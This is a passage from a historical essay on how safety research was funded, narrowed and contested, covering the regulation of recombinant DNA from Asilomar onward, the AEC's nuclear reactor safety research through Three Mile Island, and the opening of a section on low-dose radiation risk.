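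The most useful new idea was *biological containment*, which the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner promoted energetically. Scientists would build bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory, instead of relying only on walls and air filters. On the last morning the participants accepted a provisional statement, with only four or five people voting against it, including Watson and Cohen.

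The published version, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sorts experiments into four levels of risk and matches each with precautions. It also lists experiments that nobody should do yet, such as splicing genes from highly dangerous germs. The authors admit that they are guessing at many of the risks. They call for urgent research on whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab and whether foreign DNA helps or hinders them, and they say the rules should be strict at first and change as knowledge improves.

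But the experiments most likely to improve that knowledge were often restricted. Testing whether bacteria carrying virus genes can infect an animal, for example, requires making the bacteria. In his memoir, Fredrickson complained that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

### The 1976 guidelines

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting the day after Asilomar. NIH published its guidelines in mid-1976, with four levels of physical containment:

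| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Adds safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flows into the laboratory, as if the whole room were a fume hood |
| P4 | Scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets, with further barriers around them |

A second scale measured biological containment. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the new DNA. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken the strain further and send NIH data on how well it survived. They could, for example, make a strain that needs nutrients rarely found in nature and dies in sunlight or bile. The guidelines set a physical and a biological level for each type of experiment.

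Not everyone thought that weakening *E. coli* was enough. In April 1976, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described several schools of opinion. People in one school were particularly disturbed that biologists had chosen a species that can live in the gut at all.

The guidelines also banned any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. NIH explained in its draft environmental impact statement that the guidelines depended on keeping these organisms inside the laboratory. The ban was a reasonable precaution, but it left NIH with little reason to fund research on what an altered organism would do in a field or a river. A banned activity can drop off the safety research agenda as easily as one that everybody considers harmless.

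### Cambridge and Congress

In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents to study the problem. The members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February 1977. Several other towns and the states of New York and Maryland made the guidelines compulsory.

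The scientists were less calm. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, supported efforts to ban the work there, and Watson called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents", as Time reported. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* questioned the researchers' motives, arguing that scientists who could expect publications, jobs and business openings would weigh benefits and risks differently from most working people. Those interests are a reason to check the researchers' evidence, but they don't make it wrong.

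The main worry in Washington was that the guidelines did not bind private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified, but no bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, explains why. Many scientists would have accepted a law that simply extended the NIH rules to everyone, but they turned against the legislation when amendments raised the fine for violations from $5,000 to $50,000 a day and other proposals would have let local governments impose stricter rules. The American Society for Microbiology and a Harvard-based group called Friends of DNA lobbied hard, and Senator Edward Kennedy withdrew his support for the main bill.

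This political swing was against leaving gene splicing to the scientists, not against gene splicing itself. It drew a lot of official attention. Fredrickson, the NIH director, estimated that the subject took at least half his time from 1976 to 1978. The swing also gave NIH and the scientists an urgent reason to show that the risks were small.

### Which danger the experts examined

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss K-12. They agreed that it was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a germ that could cause epidemics. Many had come to doubt that a few extra genes could supply everything a bacterium needs to settle in the gut, resist the body's defences and spread to other people.

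The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, described this agreement in a letter to NIH, which scientists used effectively in Congress. Some participants tried to correct the letter. Russell reports that they complained Gorbach had overstated the consensus and extended it to points on which there was too little evidence.

In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that scientists at Falmouth and at an earlier NIH meeting concentrated on epidemics because that was the risk they could be most reassuring about, and that they paid less attention to other harms, such as a laboratory worker falling ill without infecting anyone else. Bacteria that die out in a few days can't start an epidemic, but they might still make a toxin or a hormone during that time.

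The narrowing happened in stages. At Asilomar the organisers had narrowed the question of gene splicing's dangers to laboratory accidents. By mid-1977 the argument in Washington was largely about one type of accident with one strain of bacteria, K-12. Each step made the question easier to answer with evidence, which is how science usually makes progress and needn't be dishonest. The problem comes when people treat the answer to the narrow question as an answer to the broad one. Congress had been debating how to control a whole technology, and a finding about K-12 helped to end the debate.

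### The polyoma experiments

The most direct test came from Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH. To find out whether bacteria could deliver a working virus into a mammal, they chose polyoma, which infects mice very easily and can give them tumours. Mice make antibodies to it after a tiny exposure, so a blood test reveals an infection even in an animal that looks healthy.

NIH planned to do the work in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, a former biological weapons centre in Frederick, Maryland. It would use a weakened K-12 strain of the kind Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had spent years developing. Curtiss had been one of the most worried scientists in 1974, when he promised to stop some of his own experiments. His results with K-12 changed his mind, and he published them along with an account of how his view had changed.

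In May 1977 lawyers acting for a small child in Frederick asked a federal court to stop the experiment. NIH agreed to wait until it had finished an environmental impact statement. The judge then let the experiment go ahead, finding that the bacteria were unlikely to escape and would die if they did, and that polyoma had never caused a known human disease (Smith 1978, *Mack v. Califano*). The lawsuit, brought on safety grounds, had delayed a safety test. The plaintiff's position had some basis, though, because the judge had to rely on the containment system and the harmlessness of K-12 before the test had taken place.

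Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published the results in *Science* in March 1979. They had inserted polyoma's complete DNA into a plasmid and put it in the weakened bacteria. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and no mouse became infected. The virus itself infects mice readily, so putting its DNA into bacteria had made it far less dangerous.

The team also spliced polyoma DNA into lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, with less comforting results. When lambda carried two copies end to end, injecting the spliced material could infect mice, although much less efficiently than polyoma itself. The two copies probably matter because the scientists had to cut the circular polyoma DNA open to insert it. With two in a row, a mouse cell can recover an unbroken circle. So spliced DNA could carry a working virus into an animal, but only in a particular arrangement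 and by injection, which is not how laboratory accidents usually happen.

Later that year, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* that the recent experiments had not assessed all the risks. Logically, they were surely right. A test of one mouse virus in a weakened strain provides little evidence about a bacterium that makes a human hormone, or about a strain tougher than K-12. It also doesn't test for autoimmune reactions, one of the hazards on Peterson's list. If gut bacteria made a protein similar to one of the body's own, the immune system might attack both.

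NIH's defenders reasonably replied that Rowe and Martin had used a complete, infectious virus, whereas most scientists wanted to splice in a single gene or a random fragment. If even polyoma did not infect mice from inside the bacteria, it was hard to believe that something much less dangerous would. Gene splicing had also revealed a natural barrier in 1977, when biologists found that stretches of unrelated DNA interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria can't edit these out, so they will rarely make a working protein from a raw piece of animal DNA.

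That last point is reassuring only about random fragments. A company that wants bacteria to make insulin deliberately removes the barrier by giving them a version of the gene without the interruptions. The reassuring evidence was therefore stronger for basic research than for the industrial uses that soon followed.

### Looser rules and a new industry

NIH loosened its rules before the mouse results came in. It proposed changes in September 1977, after the Falmouth meeting, and issued the revised guidelines in December 1978. These moved most experiments to lower levels of containment and exempted some of the least worrying. NIH then made further changes about every three months.

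NIH's formal programme to assess the risks came later still. The agency proposed a plan in April 1979 and adopted it that September. By then, the last serious attempt at federal legislation had failed, and the political pressure that had helped to create the programme was fading. In the official history, Talbot, an NIH official, claims only that risk experiments supplied part of the scientific support for the changes.

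Meanwhile, gene splicing had become a business. Cohen had reported the technique to Stanford's patent office in June 1974, a month before the letter calling for a pause appeared with his and Boyer's signatures. Stanford applied for the patent in November, three months before Asilomar. Yi, drawing on the university's files, reports that Berg feared publicity about the patent would derail the safety discussions. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to make drugs such as insulin with spliced genes.

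When other scientists complained about the patent, Cohen replied that it could help enforce safety, because Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi is sceptical, because the race to clone insulin shows little sign of effective control. In 1977 it emerged that researchers in San Francisco had used a plasmid before NIH certified it. They repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and Russell notes that they finished only three weeks after its certification. Yi finds that by the end of the decade, scientists were complaining less about biological hazards than about the effects of regulation and patents on competition and laboratory life.

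The government became openly favourable to recombinant DNA in 1980. The Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that an inventor could patent a living, genetically altered bacterium, and the Bayh-Dole Act made it easier for universities to own and license inventions from federally funded research. That year NIH also formally invited companies to register their experiments voluntarily, and its advisory committee began to recommend safety standards for large-scale production. Fredrickson was pleased that this had helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. By now NIH was helping to promote the technology while also writing its safety rules.

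### Evidence or interest

Wright thinks commercial competition and biologists' professional interests drove the relaxation, while Fredrickson and Berg thought the evidence did. Both explanations can be partly true, but they imply different things about what would have happened if the evidence had been worse.

The order of events fits Wright's view rather well. The lobbying began before anyone had tested polyoma in mice, Gorbach claimed too much in his letter, and NIH lowered containment before it had a plan for assessing the remaining risks. The scientists who judged those risks were often the ones whose work the rules slowed.

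But the relaxation also followed what Berg and his colleagues had recommended in 1975, when gene splicing was barely an industry: rules that began strict and changed with experience. By 1983, Talbot writes, laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years without any demonstrated hazard. That record could not have justified the decisions of 1978, and a slow harm such as cancer might not have appeared in it, but it makes it hard to argue that commerce had hidden a large and obvious danger.

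Curtiss's role is hard to explain by interests. He had built part of his career on the assumption that K-12 needed weakening, yet he strengthened the case that it didn't. The advisory committee is also hard to reconcile with Wright's account. In 1978 NIH enlarged it from 16 members to 25 and required at least six to have backgrounds in fields such as law, ethics or public health. If scientists had been loosening the rules against outsiders' better judgement, the larger committee might have slowed them down, but the changes continued.

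The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on that committee, largely takes Fredrickson's side in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He thinks the initial caution was prudent and delayed research by two or three years at most. He also describes how, in 1980 and 1981, some of the organisers of Asilomar supported proposals to abolish the committee they had themselves asked for and to make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee, in part because it reassured the public.

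Other countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, but this is weak support for the idea that the evidence was persuading everyone, because their decisions were not independent. Many governments had copied American or British rules, and Russell describes the pressure to relax them when foreign competitors did.

Wright's argument is stronger on professional interest than on commerce, at least for the years before 1979. American companies supported a federal law that would have extended the guidelines to them, and most of the opposition to the stricter bills came from university scientists. Commercial interests seem to have mattered more after 1980, when the rules were already much looser.

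The evidence on the narrow question of whether K-12 would cause epidemics was good and would probably have prevailed in any political climate. Interests better explain why that question received so much attention, and why so few people in authority asked for equally careful work on other questions. The neglected questions resemble undone science, since Signer, Rosenberg and others had asked for more research on them.

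### The omitted questions come back

Questions about altering human beings, which Baltimore had kept off the agenda at Asilomar, returned first. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission. NIH restricted his grants as a penalty. In 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics suggested that the advisory committee, which Asilomar had helped to create, could oversee such treatments. The committee took on the job, and this oversight became one of its main tasks. A working group under Walters drew up questions for researchers who wanted to put genes into patients, and the first authorised experiment took place in 1990.

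Releasing engineered organisms into the environment caused a longer fight. In the early 1980s Steven Lindow, a plant scientist at Berkeley, wanted to spray potatoes with bacteria that lacked a gene that helps ice form. He hoped they would crowd out ordinary bacteria and protect the plants from frost. NIH, which had by then replaced its flat ban with case-by-case approval, gave permission in 1983. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and a federal judge stopped the test in 1984. An appeals court agreed the next year that NIH had not properly considered the environmental effects. The first authorised sprayings in California did not happen until 1987.

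NIH was poorly prepared for this case because its safety research had concentrated on bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, while Lindow's bacteria had to survive there to be useful. Researchers could not predict from decades of experience with E. coli K-12 how far Lindow's bacteria would spread or what they might displace. A later public backlash against genetically modified crops also worried the backers of nanotechnology.

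Weapons and the deliberate alteration of dangerous germs took longest to return to the centre of policy. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It dealt with "gain-of-function" research, which gives germs new abilities, and especially with work that could make them deadlier or more contagious. The order ended federal funding for dangerous work of this kind in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy.

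In 1974 scientists asked one another to stop some recombinant DNA experiments. In 2025, after years of argument over whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory, the president instead issued an order stopping federal funding for dangerous research. He also directed officials to find ways to control such research when it receives no federal funding, a gap in regulation that Congress had failed to close in 1977.

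Three months before the order, scientists, historians and others met at Asilomar to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary. Their programme included biological weapons and organisms meant to live outside containment. Yi's article, published the same month, is one of the more critical histories of the original meeting. It describes how questions about ownership and profit were already pressing in 1975, while the official discussion stayed on technical hazards. One scientist who attended the 1975 conference later complained that it did almost nothing about the influence of big business on universities and society.

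Supporters of gain-of-function research say it can show which changes would make a virus more dangerous, and so help scientists prepare vaccines or spot a threat early. Critics answer that the knowledge is rarely worth the risk of an accident or misuse. If the supporters are even partly right, the 2025 order's pause would stop some safety research along with the dangerous work, much as the restrictions of the 1970s got in the way of testing whether spliced bacteria were dangerous.

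## Nuclear power: the agency that promotes reactors pays for their safety research

NIH drifted into promoting gene splicing while it was writing the safety rules, but the law gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both jobs. Congress created the AEC in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons, and kept nuclear technology as a government monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under AEC licences, and the AEC now had to encourage this industry and also protect the public from it. National prestige was part of the reason for the 1954 change, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, because Americans saw a lead in technology as proof that democracy and capitalism worked better than communism.

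*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) is the most detailed history of what followed. Walker wrote it as historian of the agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory work, but he had full access to its records and often criticizes the AEC. He finds that the AEC gave most of its attention and money to weapons and promotion. A single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw all its work and wanted more reactors sooner. The AEC's regulators could ask for safety research, but the division that developed new reactors controlled the money.

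Utilities would not build reactors without insurance, so the AEC asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate the damage from a severe accident. In their 1957 report, WASH-740, they assumed that a fairly small reactor about 30 miles from a city released half its radioactive fission products in bad weather. They calculated that this could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. They could not calculate how likely such an accident was, and instead collected experts' guesses. Congress limited the industry's liability later that year. In the mid-1960s Brookhaven scientists revised the study for larger reactors and got worse results, which the AEC did not publish.

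### What happens when a reactor loses its coolant

Most American reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow down neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure drops and the water rushes out, much of it as steam. The chain reaction then stops by itself, because steam is too thin to slow enough neutrons.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because fission leaves behind radioactive products that continue to decay. At first they give off about 7 percent as much heat as the reactor did at full power. A plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so its cooling system must still remove about 200 megawatts just after shutdown.

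The fuel sits in thin metal tubes, called cladding, made mostly of zirconium. When hot zirconium reacts with steam, it produces more heat, makes the tubes brittle, and releases hydrogen, which can explode. If the tubes shatter, or swell until they block the gaps between them, cooling water can't circulate and the fuel may melt. Engineers called the worst case, in which molten fuel burns down through the steel vessel and the concrete floor, the "China syndrome", after the idea that it would keep sinking toward China.

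At first the AEC relied on the containment building, a sealed structure around the reactor, to hold in anything that escaped. But reactors were quickly getting larger. In 1963 a New Jersey utility chose a 515-megawatt plant because it looked cheaper than coal, and within two years manufacturers were designing plants of 1,000 megawatts. In October 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that a melted core in a large reactor might breach the containment within hours or days. Safety therefore depended on emergency core cooling, the pumps and tanks that flood the core before it melts. Nobody had tested such a system in a large reactor under accident conditions. The AEC published Ergen's report but gave no hint of its findings in the accompanying press release.

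### Why safety research looked like doubt

Milton Shaw took over the AEC's reactor development division in late 1964. He had worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the Navy's nuclear fleet, and he believed in preventing accidents with excellent parts, backup systems and strict procedures. *The Shaw Effect* (2024), an Idaho National Laboratory chapter on his years in charge, suggests he thought it a waste of money to study, moment by moment, an accident that good engineering would prevent.

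The companies that built reactors largely agreed. In 1967 Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force, told Shaw that the AEC was spending too much on accidents with "only a remote probability". In 1968 manufacturers said that their designs were safe enough without major new research.

The Bureau of the Budget was looking for savings during the Vietnam War, and it asked the AEC why safety research should cost more when the AEC was licensing reactors it had judged to be safe. The question was awkward because the AEC both licensed reactors and funded research into their safety. Each permit officially endorsed a design, so asking for more research suggested that the AEC had endorsed it too soon. The AEC replied, reasonably, that permits to build were not licences to operate and that many safety issues remained. The Bureau still refused the large increase the AEC wanted.

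Shaw had to divide what was left between existing reactors and the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses by turning common uranium into plutonium. The AEC's commissioners and the Joint Committee expected scarce types of uranium to run out and wanted breeders built quickly. Walker reports that spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Spending on breeder safety research rose from $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 to $7 million in 1970.

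Spending on breeder safety was small compared with the cost of the whole breeder programme. Thomas Cochran, a critic of the programme, put federal spending on the breeder at $682 million from 1969 through 1972, and found that its share of federal energy research rose from 37 to 45 percent. His total averages about $170 million a year, which suggests that safety received 3 or 4 percent. This estimate is rough because Cochran's total includes construction and the safety figures cover only two of the four years.

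Safety research on the reactors that utilities were buying shrank while research on the next type, the breeder, grew. Tight budgets alone would explain a cut across the board, but not this shift. The shift didn't require anyone to be hostile to safety. Shaw accepted that important questions about water-cooled reactors were still open, but his superiors considered the breeder more urgent.

### A test reactor ten years late

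The AEC planned to find out what happens when a reactor loses its coolant. In 1963 the Phillips Petroleum Company, which ran much of the AEC's testing station in Idaho, began a $19.4 million programme to build the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, or LOFT, a small reactor that would produce 50 megawatts of heat. After some less severe experiments, operators would break an 18-inch coolant pipe, hold back the emergency water and watch the core melt. They expected to do this in the winter of 1968, but LOFT's first nuclear test did not take place until December 1978.

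Many people in Idaho blamed Shaw. When LOFT was about a tenth complete, he stopped the work to impose stricter quality standards, and some suppliers refused to bid because they found the new requirements too demanding. Phillips argued that a reactor built to have an accident did not need the same parts as a commercial plant. Shaw replied that faulty parts would spoil the results. He had some reason to worry, because workers on another Idaho reactor had recently installed all sixteen control drives backwards.

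Walker gives several causes for the delay. The AEC said Phillips managed the project badly, and money was short, although LOFT's own funding rose gradually. The AEC also changed the experiment in 1967, when it realised how much depended on emergency cooling. LOFT would now test whether the cooling worked instead of letting a meltdown run its course. The regulators supported the change, but it required a new design. Construction stopped completely from May 1968 to October 1970.

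LOFT shows how easily a safety project can drift when its sponsor has something more exciting to build, but it doesn't show a promoter deliberately killing an unwelcome experiment. The new plan also narrowed the question from what a meltdown does to whether one particular system prevents it. The AEC's outside panel of reactor experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, kept asking for research on how a core melts and how a plant might survive if emergency cooling failed. Shaw and his staff ignored requests to study designs that might survive such a failure.

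### The water that missed the core

While LOFT was delayed, Idaho engineers worked with a much cruder model called Semiscale. It used an electric heater instead of nuclear fuel, and its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. In four tests in November and December 1970, the engineers let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break.

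Semiscale was a poor copy of a real plant. It had one cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, so the emergency water had fewer ways to reach the core. But the engineers had not expected the result, and the AEC was relying on similar prediction methods to judge commercial designs.

Scientists at Oak Ridge also found that cladding might swell by more than 100 percent in an accident, whereas industry experiments had indicated no more than 60 percent. They found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, or thirty-five minutes at 1,950, although manufacturers said it would hold below 2,700.

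Stephen Hanauer, who led the AEC's internal review in early 1971, then discovered that budget cuts were about to cost eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho their jobs. The cuts had also left no money to put the Semiscale apparatus back together after staff dismantled it to build a better one. Hanauer asked where else they were in trouble without knowing it.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet until the Washington Post reported them on 26 May 1971. On 19 June the AEC announced interim rules. Cladding could not exceed 2,300 degrees in an accident, and manufacturers had to assume that any emergency water injected during the first rush of steam would be lost. Under these rules, some plants would have to run at slightly lower power. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, also asked the budget office to restore money for safety research and got $2 million. One of his senior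 officials thought the AEC needed another $30 million or $40 million.

Walker thinks the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. The Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing, dozens of plants were waiting for approval, and President Nixon had endorsed the breeder two weeks earlier. The test results were real and the AEC had to respond to them, but it issued its rules before Hanauer's group had finished its review.

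### The cooling hearings

The interim rules satisfied few critics. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, argued in July 1971 that emergency cooling was likely to fail. In December the licensing board for the Indian Point II plant, near New York City, said it lacked the information to approve an operating licence.

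The AEC opened a national hearing on its rules on 27 January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974), who wrote from the critics' side, list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as its technical adviser. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees. According to the court in *Nader v. Ray*, the safety phase ran until 11 December with few breaks. Further sessions followed in 1973.

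The critics had no test reactors, so their best evidence came from people the AEC paid. William Cottrell, who directed safety research at Oak Ridge, had already warned the AEC that a limit of 2,300 degrees might not keep cladding from turning brittle. His colleague Philip Rittenhouse testified that he and others had reservations about the rules. Engineers in Idaho doubted the computer programs the AEC used to predict the course of an accident. One of them, Carl Hocevar, was the main author of a program the AEC had accepted for calculating fuel temperatures. He later resigned to join the Union of Concerned Scientists, and complained that the AEC had adopted his group's methods but ignored the group's reports on their limitations.

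Hocevar's letter survives in *Milton Shaw*, an openly partisan essay by Barton, whose father did safety research at Oak Ridge. Barton describes a purge of scientists by Shaw and compares his methods to Stalin's. Barton also writes that Dixy Lee Ray, who became chairman of the AEC in 1973, directly succeeded Seaborg, but James Schlesinger held the job between them. The letter is better evidence than Barton's commentary, though Hocevar was also arguing a case.

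Barton also recounts that Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, told Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, that there was no longer room for him in nuclear energy because of his concern about safety. Weinberg told a similar story in his memoirs. If the story is accurate, it shows how safety research could look like disloyalty. But Weinberg had also championed a different kind of breeder from the one that Shaw and Holifield wanted, so they disagreed about more than safety.

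In 1973 Ray took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. That December the AEC lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees. In October 1974 Congress voted to abolish the AEC. The following January the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had its own research office, took over licensing, and another new agency took over reactor development.

*Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (Rofer, 2015) calls the cut in safety research the final straw that led to this split. Rofer worked in the reactor division at Los Alamos when the AEC dissolved it. The claim seems too strong, because Nixon was already planning to reorganise the government in 1971, and the 1973 oil crisis gave him a pressing reason to want a single energy agency. The hearings probably made it harder to defend keeping both duties in one agency.

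The critics had a clearer effect on research funding. In fiscal 1975, its first year, the NRC had $52 million for research, more than twice what the AEC had been spending on the safety of water-cooled reactors. The increase was large, even though the categories don't match exactly and prices had risen, and it came before any American power plant had melted its core through a loss of coolant. National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, part of a 1986 review, shows that most of this budget went to studies of how water and heat behave in accidents, and that these studies focused on large pipe breaks. The critics had thus won more money for the question they had fought about, but there had been no comparable campaign for research on other kinds of accident.

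### Calculating the odds

In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a study of how likely serious accidents were. The NRC published the final version in October 1975 as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team began with something going wrong, such as a leak, and traced how each safety system might then work or fail. They multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that accident.

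The method could change which accidents looked important. The team estimated that a large pipe break would happen about once in 10,000 years of operating one reactor, and a small break about once in 1,000 years. If emergency cooling failed one time in a hundred after either kind of break, small breaks would cause ten times as many core meltdowns as large ones because they happen more often.

The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. With 100 reactors running, that is once every 200 years. Most meltdowns would kill few people or none. The worst accident the team calculated would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and many more later through cancer, but the chance of it was about one in a billion per reactor per year. WASH-740 had given almost the same number of early deaths. WASH-1400 was reassuring because of the low odds it gave, so its reassurance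 depended heavily on whether those odds were right.

A panel under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC in 1978. It praised the method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The panel could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also criticised the summary, which compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

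In a complaint that attracted less attention, the Lewis panel also said that the NRC had not given much weight in its research or its rules to small leaks, ordinary equipment disturbances and human error, although they contributed a lot to the risk in WASH-1400.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed.

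Water poured out through the valve for more than two hours. The emergency pumps came on automatically, but an instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut the flow back. More than a hundred alarms were going off. About half the core melted. The containment held, and Idaho National Laboratory estimates that about twenty curies of radioactive iodine escaped, a tiny part of what the core contained.

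The accident added small leaks, operators and control rooms to the safety research agenda. Researchers had to ask what operators can work out from their instruments, and whether their training prepares them for a slow and confusing accident. These problems were not entirely new. The Lewis panel had given its warning, and in 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and its core survived.

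### Accident or politics

After 1979, the accident could explain changes in safety research at least as well as any political swing could. The NRC's research budgets help to separate the two:

| Fiscal year | Research budget | In 1985 prices | Share going to Idaho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $52 million | about $98 million | about 40% |
| 1981 | $209 million | about $255 million | 39% |
| 1986 (planned) | $108 million | about $105 million | under 18% |

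The budgets and shares come from a National Academies review. The 1975 and 1981 conversions use the price adjustment that the review applied to industry research, and the 1986 conversion uses assumed inflation of about 3 percent.

Some of the increase between 1975 and 1981 surely came before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, but we can't tell how much without the figures for the years in between. Idaho received roughly $60 million of the extra $157 million, and its biggest project, LOFT, had run its first nuclear test three months before the accident. Time reported on that test and on critics who pointed out that no core cooling system had ever had a real test, a complaint that went back to 1971.

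The Three Mile Island accident clearly brought in some money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress that the accident was the main reason for its request for extra funds in 1980, and Congress had already given it 146 more positions. The accident had an even clearer effect on what the research covered. The National Academies call it the main catalyst for a shift from studying large pipe breaks to studying more complex accidents, including how radioactive material travels after a core melts and whether the containment holds.

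Then the budget halved. By 1986, after allowing for inflation, it was back to about its 1975 level. The lessons of the accident still applied, but Ronald Reagan's administration was cutting civilian programmes, and support in Congress for nuclear research had weakened. LOFT was also ending, and reduced spending in Idaho accounts for about three-fifths of the fall. Even so, the NRC doubled its spending on risk assessment, so some of the new agenda survived.

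Research on operators did not do so well. The National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research* found virtually no research on human factors in the NRC's 1986 budget, seven years after operators at Three Mile Island had cut the flow from working emergency pumps. It took this gap in the budget as a sign that something was seriously wrong with how the agency set priorities. Evidently, the attention an accident draws to a problem can fade within a few years.

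Spending by the electric utilities' own research institute suggests that government research grew partly because of pressure on the government. The institute's spending on nuclear power, in 1985 prices, fell from $76.9 million in 1978 to about $71 million in each of the next two years. It should have risen if the accident had driven up research spending everywhere. The comparison is imperfect, because only about a third of the institute's nuclear work concerned safety, and utilities also paid for separate studies of severe accidents.

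### Was Shaw right?

Three Mile Island supports part of the case Shaw and his allies had made. Rockwell had objected to studies of pipes that snap in two instantly, because "things don't break that way", and wanted more work on realistic accidents. The 1979 accident began with a stuck valve and a misleading light, and better equipment or clearer procedures could have prevented it. Several layers of protection failed, but the containment kept most of the radioactivity inside.

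Shaw's methods had some success in Idaho too. The test reactor with the backward control drives set performance records after he investigated its problems, although nobody can say how much of that was his doing. The people who worked under him resented the paperwork, but they were not neutral judges of whether it was useful.

His approach was weak because backup systems help only if people use them properly. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island worked, but the operators turned them down because they misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor. Following their training more strictly would not necessarily have helped, since it had taught them to worry about overfilling the system. Writing better instructions required research on small leaks.

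Rofer goes further and suggests that the research Shaw cut might have prevented both Three Mile Island and the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima. This is possible, but it is hard to be confident about it. Shaw reduced research on water-cooled reactors but did not end it, and the original LOFT experiment was meant to study a break in a large pipe. Finishing it on time might have taught engineers little about a stuck valve, unless they had then used the reactor to study smaller leaks.

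The LOFT tests eventually addressed those questions. Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility* records 38 accident scenarios between 1978 and 1985, including a simulation of the Three Mile Island accident. In July 1985 the operators deliberately melted a bundle of test fuel, which was close to what Phillips had planned in 1968.

Some of the results would have pleased the AEC. In LOFT's first nuclear test, the core cooled sooner than computer models had predicted. According to Idaho National Laboratory, later experiments with melting fuel suggested that even if a containment failed, the public would receive far less radiation than in the most extreme theoretical scenarios. The AEC had no such results to show its critics in 1972, partly because it had done little to hurry the research.

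## Low-dose radiation: a safety question funded, dropped and revived

Reactor accidents are rare, but people routinely receive small doses of radiation from medical scans, work in nuclear plants, contaminated land and natural sources. Natural sources give the average American about 3 millisieverts (mSv) a year. The millisievert measures how much biological damage a dose can do. American law defines a low dose as anything below 100 mSv, and scientists still disagree about how much cancer such doses cause, if any.

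### A straight line to zero

Regulators deal with this uncertainty by using the *linear no-threshold model*. It assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is:

extra risk = constant × dose

The constant comes from people who received much larger doses, especially survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. Radiation protection bodies use values close to 5 percent per sievert (1,000 mSv) for fatal cancer. At 5 percent, someone who receives 10 mSv, about three years' worth of natural radiation, has an extra risk of 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. If 10,000 people each receive that dose, the model predicts five extra deaths.

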